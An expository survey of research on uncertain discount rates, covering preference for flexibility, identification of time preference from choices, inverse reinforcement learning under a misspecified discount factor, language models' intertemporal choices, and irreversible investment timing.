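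Higashi and colleagues consider a choice between $60 now with $100 next period and $100 now with $50 next period. Someone unsure of her patience may want to keep both options. A third option is a lottery with an even chance of paying nothing in either period or paying $120 now and $200 next period. If she prefers a sure $60 to an even chance of $120, and a sure $100 to an even chance of $200, the lottery is worse for her than the first option in both periods, so she would never choose it, however patient she turned out to be. If she still wanted to keep it, she would have to be unsure of something else, perhaps her attitude to risk.

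These axioms hold exactly when the value of a menu x has the form

U(x) = E[ max over (c, z) in x of (1 − α)u(c) + αU(z) ],

where c is present consumption, z is the next menu, and the average is over her beliefs about α. (For lotteries, u and U are expected values.) The maximum is inside the average because she learns α before she chooses.

Here α is the share of her total weight that she puts on future periods. If α were constant, it would equal the ordinary discount factor. If it varies around a mean m, she gives the next period α(1 − m)/(1 − α) times as much weight as the present. With a mean of 0.85, this ratio is 0.6 when she draws α = 0.8 and 1.35 when she draws α = 0.9. A "patient" draw can therefore make her prefer later consumption to present consumption, which is not the usual meaning of patience.

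### Are her beliefs really unique?

Higashi and colleagues prove that a person's choices between menus fit only one probability distribution for α. An observer can no longer double one type's utilities and halve its probability, because u and U are the same for every type and the weights 1 − α and α must add to 1.

As they acknowledge, the result depends on that convention, which makes a constant stream of consumption equally valuable to every type. Suppose that, under this convention, α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9. If the observer instead counts a unit of *present* utility as equal for both types, he must divide each type's values by 1 − α and adjust the probabilities to compensate. The same choices then imply a probability of two thirds for 0.8 and one third for 0.9. Choices between menus therefore identify the agent's beliefs only once the observer has decided how to compare the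 types.

Her later choices can help settle the question. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, by Ahn and Sarver, combines people's choices between menus with their varying later choices from those menus. If a person correctly anticipates what she will choose, the two kinds of data together identify the probability of each of her tastes and the size of her utilities under each. For example, someone who takes the $100 now in half of all periods probably draws the lower discount factor about half the time. Ahn and Sarver also describe how to recognise a person who completely overlooked a taste she turns out to have. Lu and Saito show that repeated choices alone, without menus, can also identify the distribution of random discount factors.

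*Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) offers a different solution, in which the menu a person will face depends on an event that an observer can see. Her beliefs about her tastes may depend on that event too. A job-seeker might keep one set of options in case she gets an offer and another in case she doesn't. If the probability of an offer is known, her willingness to trade flexibility in one case for flexibility in the other gives information about her beliefs.

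None of this helps much with an agent that has a single lasting factor, because it draws its type only once and there are no frequencies to observe. Choices between menus also reveal only doubt that the person expects to resolve. If she thinks she will never learn α, she values each item at its average over the possible values of α and has no reason to keep any but the best, so she chooses as if she were certain that α equals the mean. An official who never expects to resolve her doubts about the ethics of discounting would therefore not show them in her choices between menus.

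### More doubt, more flexibility

In the example with $60 or $100 now, suppose utility is proportional to money and the mean of α is 0.85. If the person had to commit, she would take $60 now and $100 later, however widely α varies around that mean. The table shows how much she gains by also keeping the other option open. Each unit is worth as much to her as an extra dollar in every period.

| Equally likely values of α | Gain from keeping both options |
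|---|---|
| 0.85 for certain | 0 |
| 0.845 or 0.855 | 0 |
| 0.80 or 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 or 0.95 | 2.19 |

The value of each option is a straight line in α. The value of a menu follows whichever line is higher, so it bends upward where the lines cross. Spreading out beliefs about α without changing their mean therefore leaves each option's expected value unchanged and never lowers the menu's. The menu gains nothing if all the possible values of α stay on one side of the bend.

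Higashi and colleagues prove a converse. Beth is more averse to commitment than Ann if she prefers a menu to a fixed plan whenever Ann does. This holds exactly when the two have the same tastes for consumption and Beth's beliefs about α are Ann's with added noise that leaves the mean unchanged.

They distinguish this from a comparison that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini had used, under which Beth desires more flexibility than Ann if she values an extra option whenever Ann does. If only one choice remains and the two women rank fixed plans alike, this means that Beth considers possible every factor that Ann does. The comparison does not measure how much either would give up for an option. Suppose Ann thinks α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, and Beth gives each of those values a probability of one quarter and 0.85 a probability of one half. Beth values every extra option that Ann values,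 but she would give up only 0.5 units to keep both options in the example, compared with Ann's 1.

### Flexibility does not always mean saving more

Higashi and colleagues show that uncertainty about their future patience can lead people to save less, even though saving keeps options open. They assume a constant interest rate and a utility of c^(1−σ)/(1 − σ), where a higher σ means a stronger preference for steady consumption. The share of her wealth that a person saves in each period then depends only on her current discount factor, α. When her beliefs about future discount factors become more dispersed but keep the same mean, that share rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1.

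Suppose the interest rate is zero and α is currently 0.5. The table compares a person who is sure α will stay at 0.5 with one who thinks each later α is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

| σ | Share saved if sure | Share saved if unsure | Wealth under a fixed plan worth 100 kept flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 27.2% | 112 |
| 2 | 70.7% | 69.9% | 108 |

The last column explains both results. The unsure person can spend more in impatient periods and less in patient ones, so each dollar she carries forward benefits her more than it would under a fixed plan. This affects her saving in the same way as a higher interest rate. Saving becomes more rewarding, but she also needs less savings to live equally well later. The first effect is stronger if σ is below 1, and the second if it is above 1. Uncertainty about the interest rate itself has the opposite effect on saving, because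 a risk-averse saver treats an uncertain return like a lower certain one.

Uncertainty about their own patience can also change which assets people hold. Higashi and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Steven Goldman, who showed that a person with a random discount factor may keep money even though other assets pay more interest. She gives up the extra interest for flexibility, because money is cheaper to spend or exchange once she learns how patient she is.

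### When the need for flexibility changes

A person may be more uncertain about her patience at some times than at others. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2014) models this with a constant discount factor and a taste for immediate consumption that varies at random. The distribution of that taste depends on an observable state of the world. Because a taste shock can work like a change in patience, random discounting is a special case. For example, a person's need for immediate money might be steady while her job is secure but unpredictable if she loses it. She would then value flexibility more when she thought layoffs were likely.

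Krishna and Sadowski explain in the working-paper version that earlier models of flexibility in the tradition of Kreps could not handle a problem like saving, in which each choice also determines the options in every later period. Their own model values menus recursively, as the formula for random discounting does. An observer can then use a person's choices to identify both her discount factor and her beliefs about how the state of the world will change. As before, a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to more dispersed beliefs.

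How long a taste lasts also matters. Krishna and Sadowski (2021), in *Randomly evolving tastes and delayed commitment*, connect a person's desire to delay commitment with the correlation of her tastes over time. In an example with invented numbers, an agent knows that its discount factor is 0.95 this year. Next year it must choose between 10 units at once and 16 units a year later. The 16 units will be worth 15.2 to it if its discount factor is still 0.95, and 8 if it has dropped to 0.5. If the discount factor is certain to last, the agent can commit to the 16 units now and lose nothing. If there is an even chance of a drop, it loses 1 unit on average by committing now. An agent that already knows its discount factor therefore has less reason to delay commitment when that factor is more persistent. For an agent that doesn't know its discount factor, persistence can make learning more useful,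 because what it learns will still apply later.

*Preferences with Taste Shock Representations* (2016) uses this theory to predict that, if changing tastes cause some of the movement in asset prices, investors should demand a larger extra return on hard-to-sell assets when prices are more volatile. This pattern would be weak evidence of changing patience, though, because investors who merely fear being forced to sell at a bad time would produce it too.

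### What an open option can cost

If the agent in the running example must give up half a unit to leave the choice open, it should do so only if its chance of learning its type in time is at least 23 percent. The half unit could be a fee, lost interest or the effort of keeping both possibilities available.

Delay can also make keeping options open worse than committing early. Suppose the agent will learn its type only at date 2. It can postpone the early reward until then, and the late reward still arrives at date 3. If it turns out to be patient, it waits for the 16 units, which are worth 14.44 at date 1. If it turns out to be impatient, it takes the 10 units at date 2, which are worth only 5 at date 1. The average is 9.72, so the agent does better to take the 10 units at date 1 without learning its type. If the early reward expires after date 1, waiting is worth even less. Only the late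 reward is left when the agent learns its type, so waiting is the same as choosing the 16 units in advance, which is worth 9.22 on average.

Choosing can be unpleasant or tiring. The discounted logit model, which economists often fit to data on repeated choices, leaves this out. In that model, each option gets its own random boost in utility, and the value of a menu is the logarithm of the sum of eᵛ over its options, where v is an option's ordinary value. If a menu has only one option, adding a copy of it therefore raises the menu's value by ln 2, or about 0.69, although the copy gives the agent nothing new. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, add a parameter for how much the agent dislikes choosing from larger menus. If that dislike is strong enough, the agent prefers to drop options it expects to be poor.

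Someone may also dislike waiting without having a low discount factor. She might care almost as much about next year's pleasures as this year's and still hate every month spent waiting for exam results. Suppose the patient type in the running example loses w units in each of the two years it waits for the late reward. These losses total 1.95w units when it discounts them to date 1. If w is above about 2.3, they outweigh the 4.44 units it would gain by waiting, so it takes the early reward, as the impatient type does. Learning its discount factor then has no option value, because the agent would make the same choice whichever type it turned out to be.

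Keeping a choice open doesn't always bring the information that would make doing so valuable. In Cooke's *Preference discovery and experimentation*, the agent learns how much it likes something only by consuming it, so it would learn nothing about its tastes if it kept all its options and tried none of them. It may have to accept a worse option now to make a better choice later.

### Option value and the weight on the far future

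Doubt about patience also makes an agent that averages its discount functions give more weight to distant rewards. This is easy to confuse with option value, but it doesn't depend on learning anything and can favour an early commitment. In the running example, the late reward has these values at date 0:

| How the agent treats its two factors | Value at date 0 |
|---|---|
| Uses the average factor, 0.725 | 6.10 |
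| Averages the discount functions and commits to the late reward | 7.86 |
| Learns its type by date 1, then takes the better reward | 9.36 |

Averaging the discount functions adds 1.76 units to the value of the late reward, even if the agent never learns its type. The further gain of 1.50 is option value, which the agent gets only if it keeps the choice open and learns its type in time.

For an agent unsure of its taste or its values, the two effects can conflict. If it leaves the choice open and learns nothing, it will take the early reward at date 1, which it values at 7.25 at date 0. With a chance q of learning its type, an open choice is worth 7.25 + 2.11q. Committing to the late reward is worth 7.86, so leaving the choice open is better only if q is above 29 percent. An agent unsure of a hazard doesn't face this conflict, because if it survives to date 1 without learning anything else,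 it will still wait for the late reward.

The possibility that the far future deserves more weight matters more over longer periods. Suppose an official thinks the right yearly discount factor is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5, and treats a unit of utility now as equal under both. She must make a final decision today on whether to build a sea wall that would lower utility by 10 units now and raise it by 60 in twenty years. If she averaged the two factors, she would value the benefit at 0.1 units and refuse. She averages the discount functions instead, so she values it at 10.75 units and builds the wall, although she can never undo it. A good argument about discounting that reached her next year would come too late to affect the decision, so she has no option value to weigh against building.

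## Can an agent find out its own discount rate?

An agent that gives something up to keep its options open is relying on learning its discount rate in time to use them. If the rate reflects a hazard, such as the risk that the agent won't survive to receive later rewards, the agent learns about it by surviving. Survival gives no evidence about how strongly an agent prefers early rewards, so an agent unsure of that preference has to study its past choices or think harder about what it wants. An official who is unsure which rate is right can only reflect, because her past choices show at most which rate she used.

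### What past choices reveal

Suppose the agent whose yearly discount factor is either 0.95 or 0.5 remembers taking 10 units immediately instead of 16 units two years later. If it knew its factor at the time, the choice shows that it is the impatient type, because it would have taken the 10 only if its factor was below 0.79. If it was already unsure, it averaged the later reward's value under the two factors, got 9.22, and took the 10 whichever type it was. In that case, the agent can learn from the choice only what it believed about its patience, which it already knew.

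An agent can learn about its true discount factor from its past choices only if that factor influenced them in ways the agent did not foresee. A saver who plans every month to put money aside but spends it instead may learn something about her patience, though she still has to work out whether impatience caused the spending.

An agent will find it hard to work out its own discount rate, because slowly growing rewards produce the same behaviour as fast discounting. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, an agent should wait while a reward grows faster, in percentage terms, than the agent discounts it. The moment someone stops waiting shows only that the two rates are equal. Suppose a woman fells a 20-year-old tree that has grown by the same volume every year. In year 20 that growth is 5 percent of the tree's volume, so she seems to discount at 5 percent a year. But if she expected timber prices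 to fall by 3 percent a year, waiting would have earned her only 2 percent, so her discount rate is 2 percent.

Aversion to risk can also look like impatience. In the same model, a reward that grows at an average rate g with volatility σ is worth as much as one certain to grow at g − ησ²/2, where η measures this aversion. If g is 5 percent, σ is 20 percent and η is 2, the equivalent certain growth rate is only 1 percent a year. Someone who refuses to wait for this reward may have a discount rate barely above 1 percent.

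Tannira and Bettencourt also calculate when people with different levels of education should retire. They give everyone the same mortality hazard and no other reason to discount, but let the wages of more educated people rise later and by more. The best retirement ages range from 62 to 67. A researcher who ignored these wage differences would conclude that the groups differ in patience.

### Why economists often assume a factor of 0.95

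Economists face this problem when they study repeated decisions that affect later ones, such as whether to take a training course. They observe how often people choose each option and try to infer both the utilities and the discount factor. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that this is impossible without further assumptions, because for any discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of utilities fits the choices perfectly. Researchers therefore usually fix the factor in advance at a plausible value such as 0.95, as Abbring and Daljord point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018).

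Suppose a worker takes a training course half the times it is offered because she is indifferent between taking it and skipping it. The course takes unpleasant effort now and will be worth 2 units to her next year. Since she is indifferent, the unpleasantness must equal the present value of the benefit, which is 1.9 units if her discount factor is 0.95 and 1 unit if it is 0.5. An observer who can't measure how unpleasant she finds the effort can't tell which discount factor she has.

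A common solution is to find an event that changes future payoffs without changing present ones, which economists call an exclusion restriction. If next year's benefit rises from 2 units to 3, the course becomes more attractive by 0.95 units to a patient worker and by 0.5 to an impatient one. In the standard model, where random influences also affect each choice, the share who take the course rises from 50 percent to 72 percent among patient workers and to 62 percent among impatient ones. Researchers have used the expected resale price of textbooks and the expected quality of future video games for this purpose.

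Abbring and Daljord prove that such an event does not generally identify a single discount factor. Leaving aside values near 1, it narrows the possibilities to a finite list. Several values can fit because most events change payoffs at more than one date. Suppose a new rule adds 1.45 units to the value of the course next year and subtracts 1 unit the year after. The rule's present value is 1.45γ − γ², which is 0.475 whether γ is 0.95 or 0.5, so agents with either discount factor would respond in the same way.

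A second event usually rules out the false answer, because only the true factor has to fit both. One event is enough for some simple decisions, such as when to stop an activity for good or when to replace a machine. But all these results assume that the economist knows how the random influences on choice are distributed. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that, with almost no assumptions about those influences, observed choices are consistent with any discount factor.

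Unlike the economist, the worker may remember how unpleasant the course was and what she expected to gain from it. If she can put both on the same scale, and knows that the unpleasantness amounted to 1.9 units rather than 1, she can work out that her discount factor is 0.95.

### Inferring goals with the wrong discount factor

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent can take. The method also has to assume how the agent discounts future rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about the goals.

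They explain this with an agent that can go straight to its destination or make a detour. To add some numbers, suppose the direct route pays 5 units. Under one possible reward function, the detour pays nothing. Under another, it pays 950 units immediately and loses 1,000 at the next step. If the discount factor is 0.95, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, so an agent with either reward function takes the direct route. If the factor is 0.94, the detour is worth 950 − 940 = 10 units under the second reward function, so an agent with that function makes the detour. An observer who sees an agent with a factor of 0.94 go straight, and wrongly assumes a factor of 0.95, might attribute the second reward function to it, although an agent with that function would have made the detour.

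Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, when the inferred and true reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in reverse order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. But an observer who misjudges how randomly the agent chooses among its options can still infer the right ranking.

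The theorem describes the worst case, and the example depends on two enormous payoffs that almost cancel. An observer with good reason to exclude such reward functions might do much better. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but warn that it is hard to be sure the remaining reward functions include the true one.

Hyperbolic discounting makes the inference even harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a woman who discounts by 1/(1 + t) and can buy a gym membership for 1 unit. Exercising would give her −16 units in the next period and 30 in the period after. At first the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. When the time comes to exercise, doing so is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home instead. An observer has to decide which of her two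 rankings reflects what she wants. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents that do not discount exponentially, behaviour does not generally contain enough information to determine which course of action is best for them.

Her behaviour does give evidence about *why* she discounts. If her hyperbolic discounting came from an unknown hazard, surviving the first period would have changed her discount function to 1/(1 + t/2). Exercising would then be worth −16 + 20 = 4, and she would do it. An observer who follows an agent over time can therefore distinguish some hazards from tastes, which is impossible from one day's choices.

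### Choices that vary

People often answer the same question differently at different times. Lu and Saito (2018), in *Random Intertemporal Choice*, use this variation to recover a distribution of discount functions. In their model, a person draws a discount function at random each time she chooses, while her utility from consumption stays fixed. The share of times she picks an option equals the probability that she draws a discount function favouring it.

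Suppose a person draws a yearly discount factor of 0.95 or 0.5 with equal probability before each choice. An observer repeatedly offers her a choice between 10 units now and a larger amount in a year.

| Units offered in a year | She waits if her factor is above | Share of choices in which she waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 19 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 21 | 0.48 | 100% |

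The share jumps when the offer passes 10/0.95 ≈ 10.5 and again when it passes 10/0.5 = 20. An observer can work out the two discount factors from where the jumps occur and their probabilities from the size of each jump. Lu and Saito prove that choices between pairs of options are enough to recover the distribution, however many dates and discount functions it involves. They extend the result to people whose tastes also vary. An observer can measure the variation in taste from choices that concern only one period, and any further randomness must come from discounting.

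The method cannot distinguish a person whose patience varies from a group of people with different fixed discount factors, since a group split equally between the two types would produce the same table. Lu and Saito cite a two-year field experiment by Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger in which individuals' measured discounting changed but the distribution across the group stayed the same.

The method also recovers beliefs if beliefs drive the choices. An agent that is unsure which of two *lasting* factors it has would value a unit in a year at 0.725 every time, so it would refuse every offer below 13.8 units and accept every offer above that. Choices over longer delays would reveal the rest of its mixture discount function, but not which factor it has.

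*Variable time preference*, by He, Golman and Bhatia, tests whether varying patience could explain choices that researchers usually attribute to hyperbolic discounting. In their model, a person discounts exponentially, but her discount factor varies from one choice to the next, and her choices include some random error. Suppose she chooses between $5 now and $10 in a month, and her monthly factor varies evenly between 0.23 and 0.73. She usually takes the $5. If both payments are delayed by another month, she usually takes the $10. When her factor is high, the two delayed payments differ a lot in value to her, so she reliably picks the $10. When it is low, both are worth little to her, so her choice is closer to random.

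In two experiments, 89 students made hypothetical choices between $100 and another sum three, six or nine months later. The $100 was available immediately or after a delay of up to nine months. Each student faced 60 different pairs four times, which let the researchers separate consistent preferences from variation in the answers. They analysed the answers of 81 students and compared seven models, three of which appear below. The log-likelihoods include a penalty for complexity, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

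| Model | Total log-likelihood, experiments 1 and 2 | Students it fitted best, experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, varying factor | −3011, −3391 | 21%, 24% |
| Exponential, fixed factor | −3070, −3401 | 10%, 26% |
| Generalised hyperbola | −3052, −3428 | 38%, 19% |

The varying discount factor gave the best total fit in both experiments, but the generalised hyperbola was the best model for more individuals (28 percent, against 22 percent for the varying factor). The varying factor had the better total because the students it suited gave much stronger evidence for it. These results therefore don't show that most people are exponential discounters with variable patience. An agent with a gamma prior over one constant rate also discounts according to a generalised hyperbola, so the comparison is partly between uncertainty about a lasting rate and uncertainty about a rate that changes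 with every choice.

The experiments also produced little diminishing impatience to explain. In the first, students chose the later payment 65.9 percent of the time when the earlier one was immediate and 67.8 percent when it was nine months away. In the second, the share rose only from 47.6 to 49.1 percent. The length of the wait mattered much more than when it began. At the same annual interest rates, students in the first experiment accepted a three-month wait 57.5 percent of the time and a nine-month wait 73 percent of the time.

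The clearest evidence that patience varies came from 12 pairs in which the later payment was also the smaller one. No discount factor between 0 and 1 makes that payment better, so choosing it must be a mistake. Students chose it about 4 percent of the time. In models with a fixed discount function, all inconsistency has to come from mistakes, and these models predicted considerably more of these errors. The model with a varying discount factor predicted about 6 percent, because some of the inconsistency in it comes from changes in patience.

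### Is it impatience at all?

A perfectly patient agent can look impatient if it can't see clearly how good a distant reward will be. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent that gives equal weight to utility at every date but has to estimate future utility by imagining it. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors grow with distance. The agent knows this, so it adjusts each estimate towards the average for rewards of that kind. If a reward t periods away is really worth u and the average is μ, the agent's forecast is typically

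μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

Here α is the error variance for one period of delay, divided by the variance of the rewards. The formula for D(t) follows from Bayes' rule if the error variance grows in proportion to the delay. If μ is zero, the forecast is D(t)u, and the agent behaves like a hyperbolic discounter.

Suppose such an agent chooses between 10 units at date 1 and 16 at date 3, with μ at zero and α at 0.35. At date 0 its typical forecasts of the two rewards are 7.4 and 7.8, so it plans to wait. At date 1 it sees the early reward clearly and values it at 10, but its typical forecast of the later one is 9.4, so it takes the early reward. It changes its mind, like the agent that keeps its probabilities at one half, but it does not want to bind itself to its earlier plan because it trusts its later judgement more.

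Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by about 10 percent per second in an abstract task on a computer, but showed very little discounting in a similar task that resembled foraging. A stable discount rate should have appeared in both tasks. Gabaix and Laibson argue that people, too, should seem more patient when they have relevant experience or more time to think.

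An agent can check whether this explanation applies to it by getting better information about a distant reward and seeing whether it then gives the reward more weight. It can also look at how it values distant rewards that are worse than usual. Suppose the average reward of some kind is worth 10 units, a particular one is worth 2, and D(t) is one half. The noisy forecaster expects about 6 units from that reward, more than the 2 it would expect if the reward were immediate. An impatient agent with the same D(t) would value it at 1.

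In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) measured this kind of noise directly. Participants chose between food-delivery vouchers with different dates, or between hypothetical sums of money. After each decision, they said how likely their stated value for the later payment was to match its true value to them. They expressed some doubt in 75 to 80 percent of decisions, and diminishing impatience was five times larger in those decisions than in the rest.

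Participants who were unsure valued a payment in one year much like a payment in two. Enke and Graeber suggest that people combine their own valuation with a default answer that does not depend on the delay. Suppose someone has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 but gives half the weight to a default of 0.6. She then values a unit in one year at 0.75 and a unit in ten years at 0.47. She seems to discount by 25 percent over one year, but by only about 7 percent a year over ten.

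The researchers also made some decisions harder by distracting participants or presenting the amounts and dates as arithmetic problems. Choices then became more hyperbolic, so difficulty was a cause of the pattern. But doubt did not predict present bias, the extra impatience people show when the earlier payment is immediate. Enke and Graeber think this bias is real and separate from noise.

This evidence doesn't show that participants' uncertainty is entirely about the task rather than their preferences. A participant who doubts her answer may have trouble with the calculation, or she may not know how patient she is. Enke and Graeber's question measures both kinds of doubt together. Only the experiments with distraction and arithmetic isolate trouble with the calculation.

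### Reflection, and the answers of language models

Reflection can reduce the part of apparent impatience that comes from poor forecasts or difficult calculations, but it is less clear that it can reveal the agent's underlying time preference. Enke and Graeber unexpectedly told participants that a poll of economists had advised choosing the most patient option. Participants who had been unsure of their answers were twice as likely as the others to change them towards greater patience. This confirms that they doubted their first answers, but it doesn't show that the new ones suited them better. The same advice would make the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 wait for the 16 units, losing 3 units by its own valuation at date 0.

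Researchers can compare what a language model says about its time preference with what it chooses. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums in one week. Asked how it had decided when to switch, the model replied that it had no personal preferences, no sense of time and no use for money, and that it had estimated a switching point from research on human discounting. It therefore denied having a time preference, although its choices implied a human one. Its answer and its choices are consistent only if the choices were predictions about people. One conversation can't settle whether they were, and a model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it produced the answer.

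A model's choices may not imply any discount rate. An orderly discounter chooses the later payment more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not show this pattern, including several trained to reason at length. Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B were among the least orderly, but both are small by the standards of late 2026, so larger models may do better.

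*EconEvals* (2025) handles this problem by calculating an implied interest rate only for models whose choices are consistent enough. Each model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. In a separate test, the researchers specify an interest rate between 1 and 20 percent in the prompt and check whether the model applies it correctly. This helps distinguish impatience from bad arithmetic, which is hard to do with people. But because the model is choosing for someone else, the rate may reflect what it assumes users want.

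Language models also offer evidence that people's choices do not. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses choices that a model can answer with a single word or symbol, so that researchers can alter the model's internal activity at that point and see whether its answer changes. According to the paper, describing a model's time preference requires fitting a discount function to its answers and testing whether it stays the same across contexts. The functions that describe people may not be the best ones for AI agents. If the fitted function changes with the wording of the question, the model has no single discount rate to find.

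## Does an uncertain discount rate delay irreversible steps?

When an agent cannot find out its discount rate, the uncertainty gives more weight to the years after an irreversible step, such as felling a tree, selling a business or building a sea wall. This can make the agent act later or sooner, depending mainly on whether the step brings its benefits at once or over many years.

### A reward that grows while the agent waits

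Suppose a reward grows from zero by one unit a year until the agent collects it, which it can do only once. At date T, the reward's percentage growth rate is 1/T, which falls over time. Tannira and Bettencourt calculate that an agent sure of a 5 percent discount rate collects at date 20, when the growth rate has fallen to 5 percent.

Now suppose the agent has an exponential prior over its rate, with a mean of 5 percent. Its discount function is 1/(1 + 0.05t), so collecting at date T is worth

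T/(1 + 0.05T) = 20T/(20 + T).

This is 10 units for date 20, 15 for date 60 and 19 for date 380. The amount keeps rising towards 20 without reaching it, so for any date, a later one looks better. At date 0 the agent therefore plans to wait forever, although it gets nothing if it never collects.

What it does next depends on whether it learns from the passing of time. If the rate reflects a taste, the agent learns nothing and applies the same discount function afresh at every date. At date s it can take s units now or wait u more years for s + u. It prefers to wait if

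(s + u)/(1 + 0.05u) > s, which simplifies to s < 20.

Before date 20 the agent wants to wait, and after that it wants to collect at once. It acts on the same date as an agent that is sure its discount rate is 5 percent, although at date 0 it planned something quite different.

If the rate is an unknown hazard, the agent's expected hazard after surviving to date s is 1/(20 + s), which is always below the reward's growth rate of 1/s. Waiting u more years raises the reward's expected value from s to (s + u)(20 + s)/(20 + s + u), a gain of 20u/(20 + s + u). This gain is positive at every date, so the agent keeps waiting for as long as it survives. It has a one in four chance of surviving to date 60.

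This agent is time consistent but has no best plan to follow, so it would do better to commit itself to almost any date. The exponential prior again causes the problem, because it makes hazards close to zero too likely. The table shows results for gamma priors with the same mean and a higher shape parameter.

| Belief about the rate (mean 5%) | Date if the agent updates on survival | Date if it never updates |
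|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5% | 20 | 20 |
| Gamma with shape 4 | 27 | 20 |
| Gamma with shape 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Exponential | Never | 20 |

Adding a small, known rate of pure impatience to the hazard also restores a best date for the agent with the exponential prior. At a rate of 1 percent, it collects at about date 36. Uncertainty about a hazard delays the step in all these cases, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how likely the agent thinks very low hazards are.

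### When the rate itself will change

Firms face a related problem because interest rates change. Ingersoll and Ross (1992), in *Waiting to Invest*, argued that a firm should not accept every project that is worth more than it costs, because a project that can wait "competes with itself postponed". If future interest rates are uncertain, this holds even for a project with certain payoffs.

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays a sure 106 one year after the firm starts it. The interest rate is 5 percent now, and next year it will be either 1 or 9 percent, with equal probability. Starting now yields a profit of 106/1.05 − 100 = 0.95. If the firm waits and the rate falls to 1 percent, the profit will be 4.95. If the rate rises to 9 percent, the firm will drop the project and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 4.95/1.05 = 2.36 now, more than twice as much as starting. If the rate were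 certain to stay at 5 percent, waiting would reduce the present value of the profit to 0.91, and the firm should start at once.

The gain from waiting is larger for projects that pay off later. If the project paid a sure 164.4 after ten years, starting now would yield about the same profit as before. But if the rate fell to 1 percent and stayed there, the profit would be almost 49, so waiting would be worth about 23. *Waiting to Invest* considers a firm that can start a project of fixed length at any time, and the value of the right to choose when to start depends on the project's length. *Cashflow Immediacy and the Value of Investment Timing* extends this result and finds that the right is worth more if more of the cash arrives late.

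In *Investment Hysteresis Under Stochastic Interest Rates*, Dias and Shackleton (2005) review later work in which more volatile interest rates always slow irreversible investment. In their own model, a firm can also sell what it has built at a loss. They find a range of interest rates at which the firm neither builds nor sells, and this range widens quickly even if the unrecoverable cost is very small.

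All these results concern market rates, which a firm can look up, so a firm that waits a year is sure to know the new rate before it decides. The same arithmetic applies to a person who draws a new discount factor each year, learns it when the year begins and accepts it as her own. If her rate is 5 percent now and will be 1 or 9 percent next year, she too should put off a step that gives up 100 units of utility and returns 106 a year later. An official who may never resolve her doubts about the ethics of discounting cannot count on learning her rate by waiting, so any reason for her to wait must come from the mixture discount function itself.

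### Two models with opposite answers

Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *Weighted discounting*, found that greater uncertainty about the discount rate delays investment. Wei and Wei found that diminishing impatience, which such uncertainty produces, brings investment forward. Both papers use the same class of discount functions, but "investment" means something different in each.

*Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications* (Wei, 2016) sets out the model in which uncertainty causes delay. An agent can pay a cost I at any time to receive a project's current value, x, as a lump sum. This value rises and falls by random percentages. The agent keeps the same probabilities for its discount rates however long it has waited. It is sophisticated and cannot bind its later selves, so it looks for a rule that they will all want to follow too. The rule is to invest once x reaches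 a threshold x*.

While x is below x*, the plan to invest at x* is worth (x/x*)^µ(r) × (x* − I) to an agent with a known rate r. The first factor is the average discount on the wait. The exponent µ(r) is the positive solution of

½σ²µ² + (b − ½σ²)µ = r,

where b is the project's average growth rate and σ its volatility. An unsure agent averages this value over its possible rates. At the threshold, the averaged curve must meet the line x − I without a kink, so its slope there must be 1. If A is the average of µ(r), that slope is A(x* − I)/x*, and hence

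x* = I × A/(A − 1).

The exponent µ(r) rises with r, but by less and less. Spreading out the possible rates without changing their mean therefore lowers A and raises the threshold, so the agent waits for a more valuable project.

The formula applies only if every possible discount rate is above the project's growth rate. One of Wei's examples breaks this condition, because it assigns a 20 percent chance to a discount rate of 0.75 percent while the project grows by 1 percent a year. Waiting then has unlimited expected value, much as an agent with an exponential prior never has a reason to stop in the case of the growing reward.

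In Wei and Wei's model, a firm can add capacity at any time, at a cost of K per unit, and can never sell it. Demand rises and falls by random percentages with no trend. Each extra unit of capacity brings in profit from then on, and the firm expands when the yearly profit from one more unit reaches

K × E[µ(r)] / E[(µ(r) − 1)/r],

where µ(r) is the same exponent as before, with b at zero. The table applies both formulas to a cost of 100, a volatility of 20 percent a year and no trend.

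| Belief about the rate | Lump sum: invest when the project is worth | Capacity: expand when an extra unit earns, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | 373 | 3.7 |
| Certainly 5% | 186 | 9.3 |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 198 | 7.3 |
| Certainly 9% | 160 | 14.4 |

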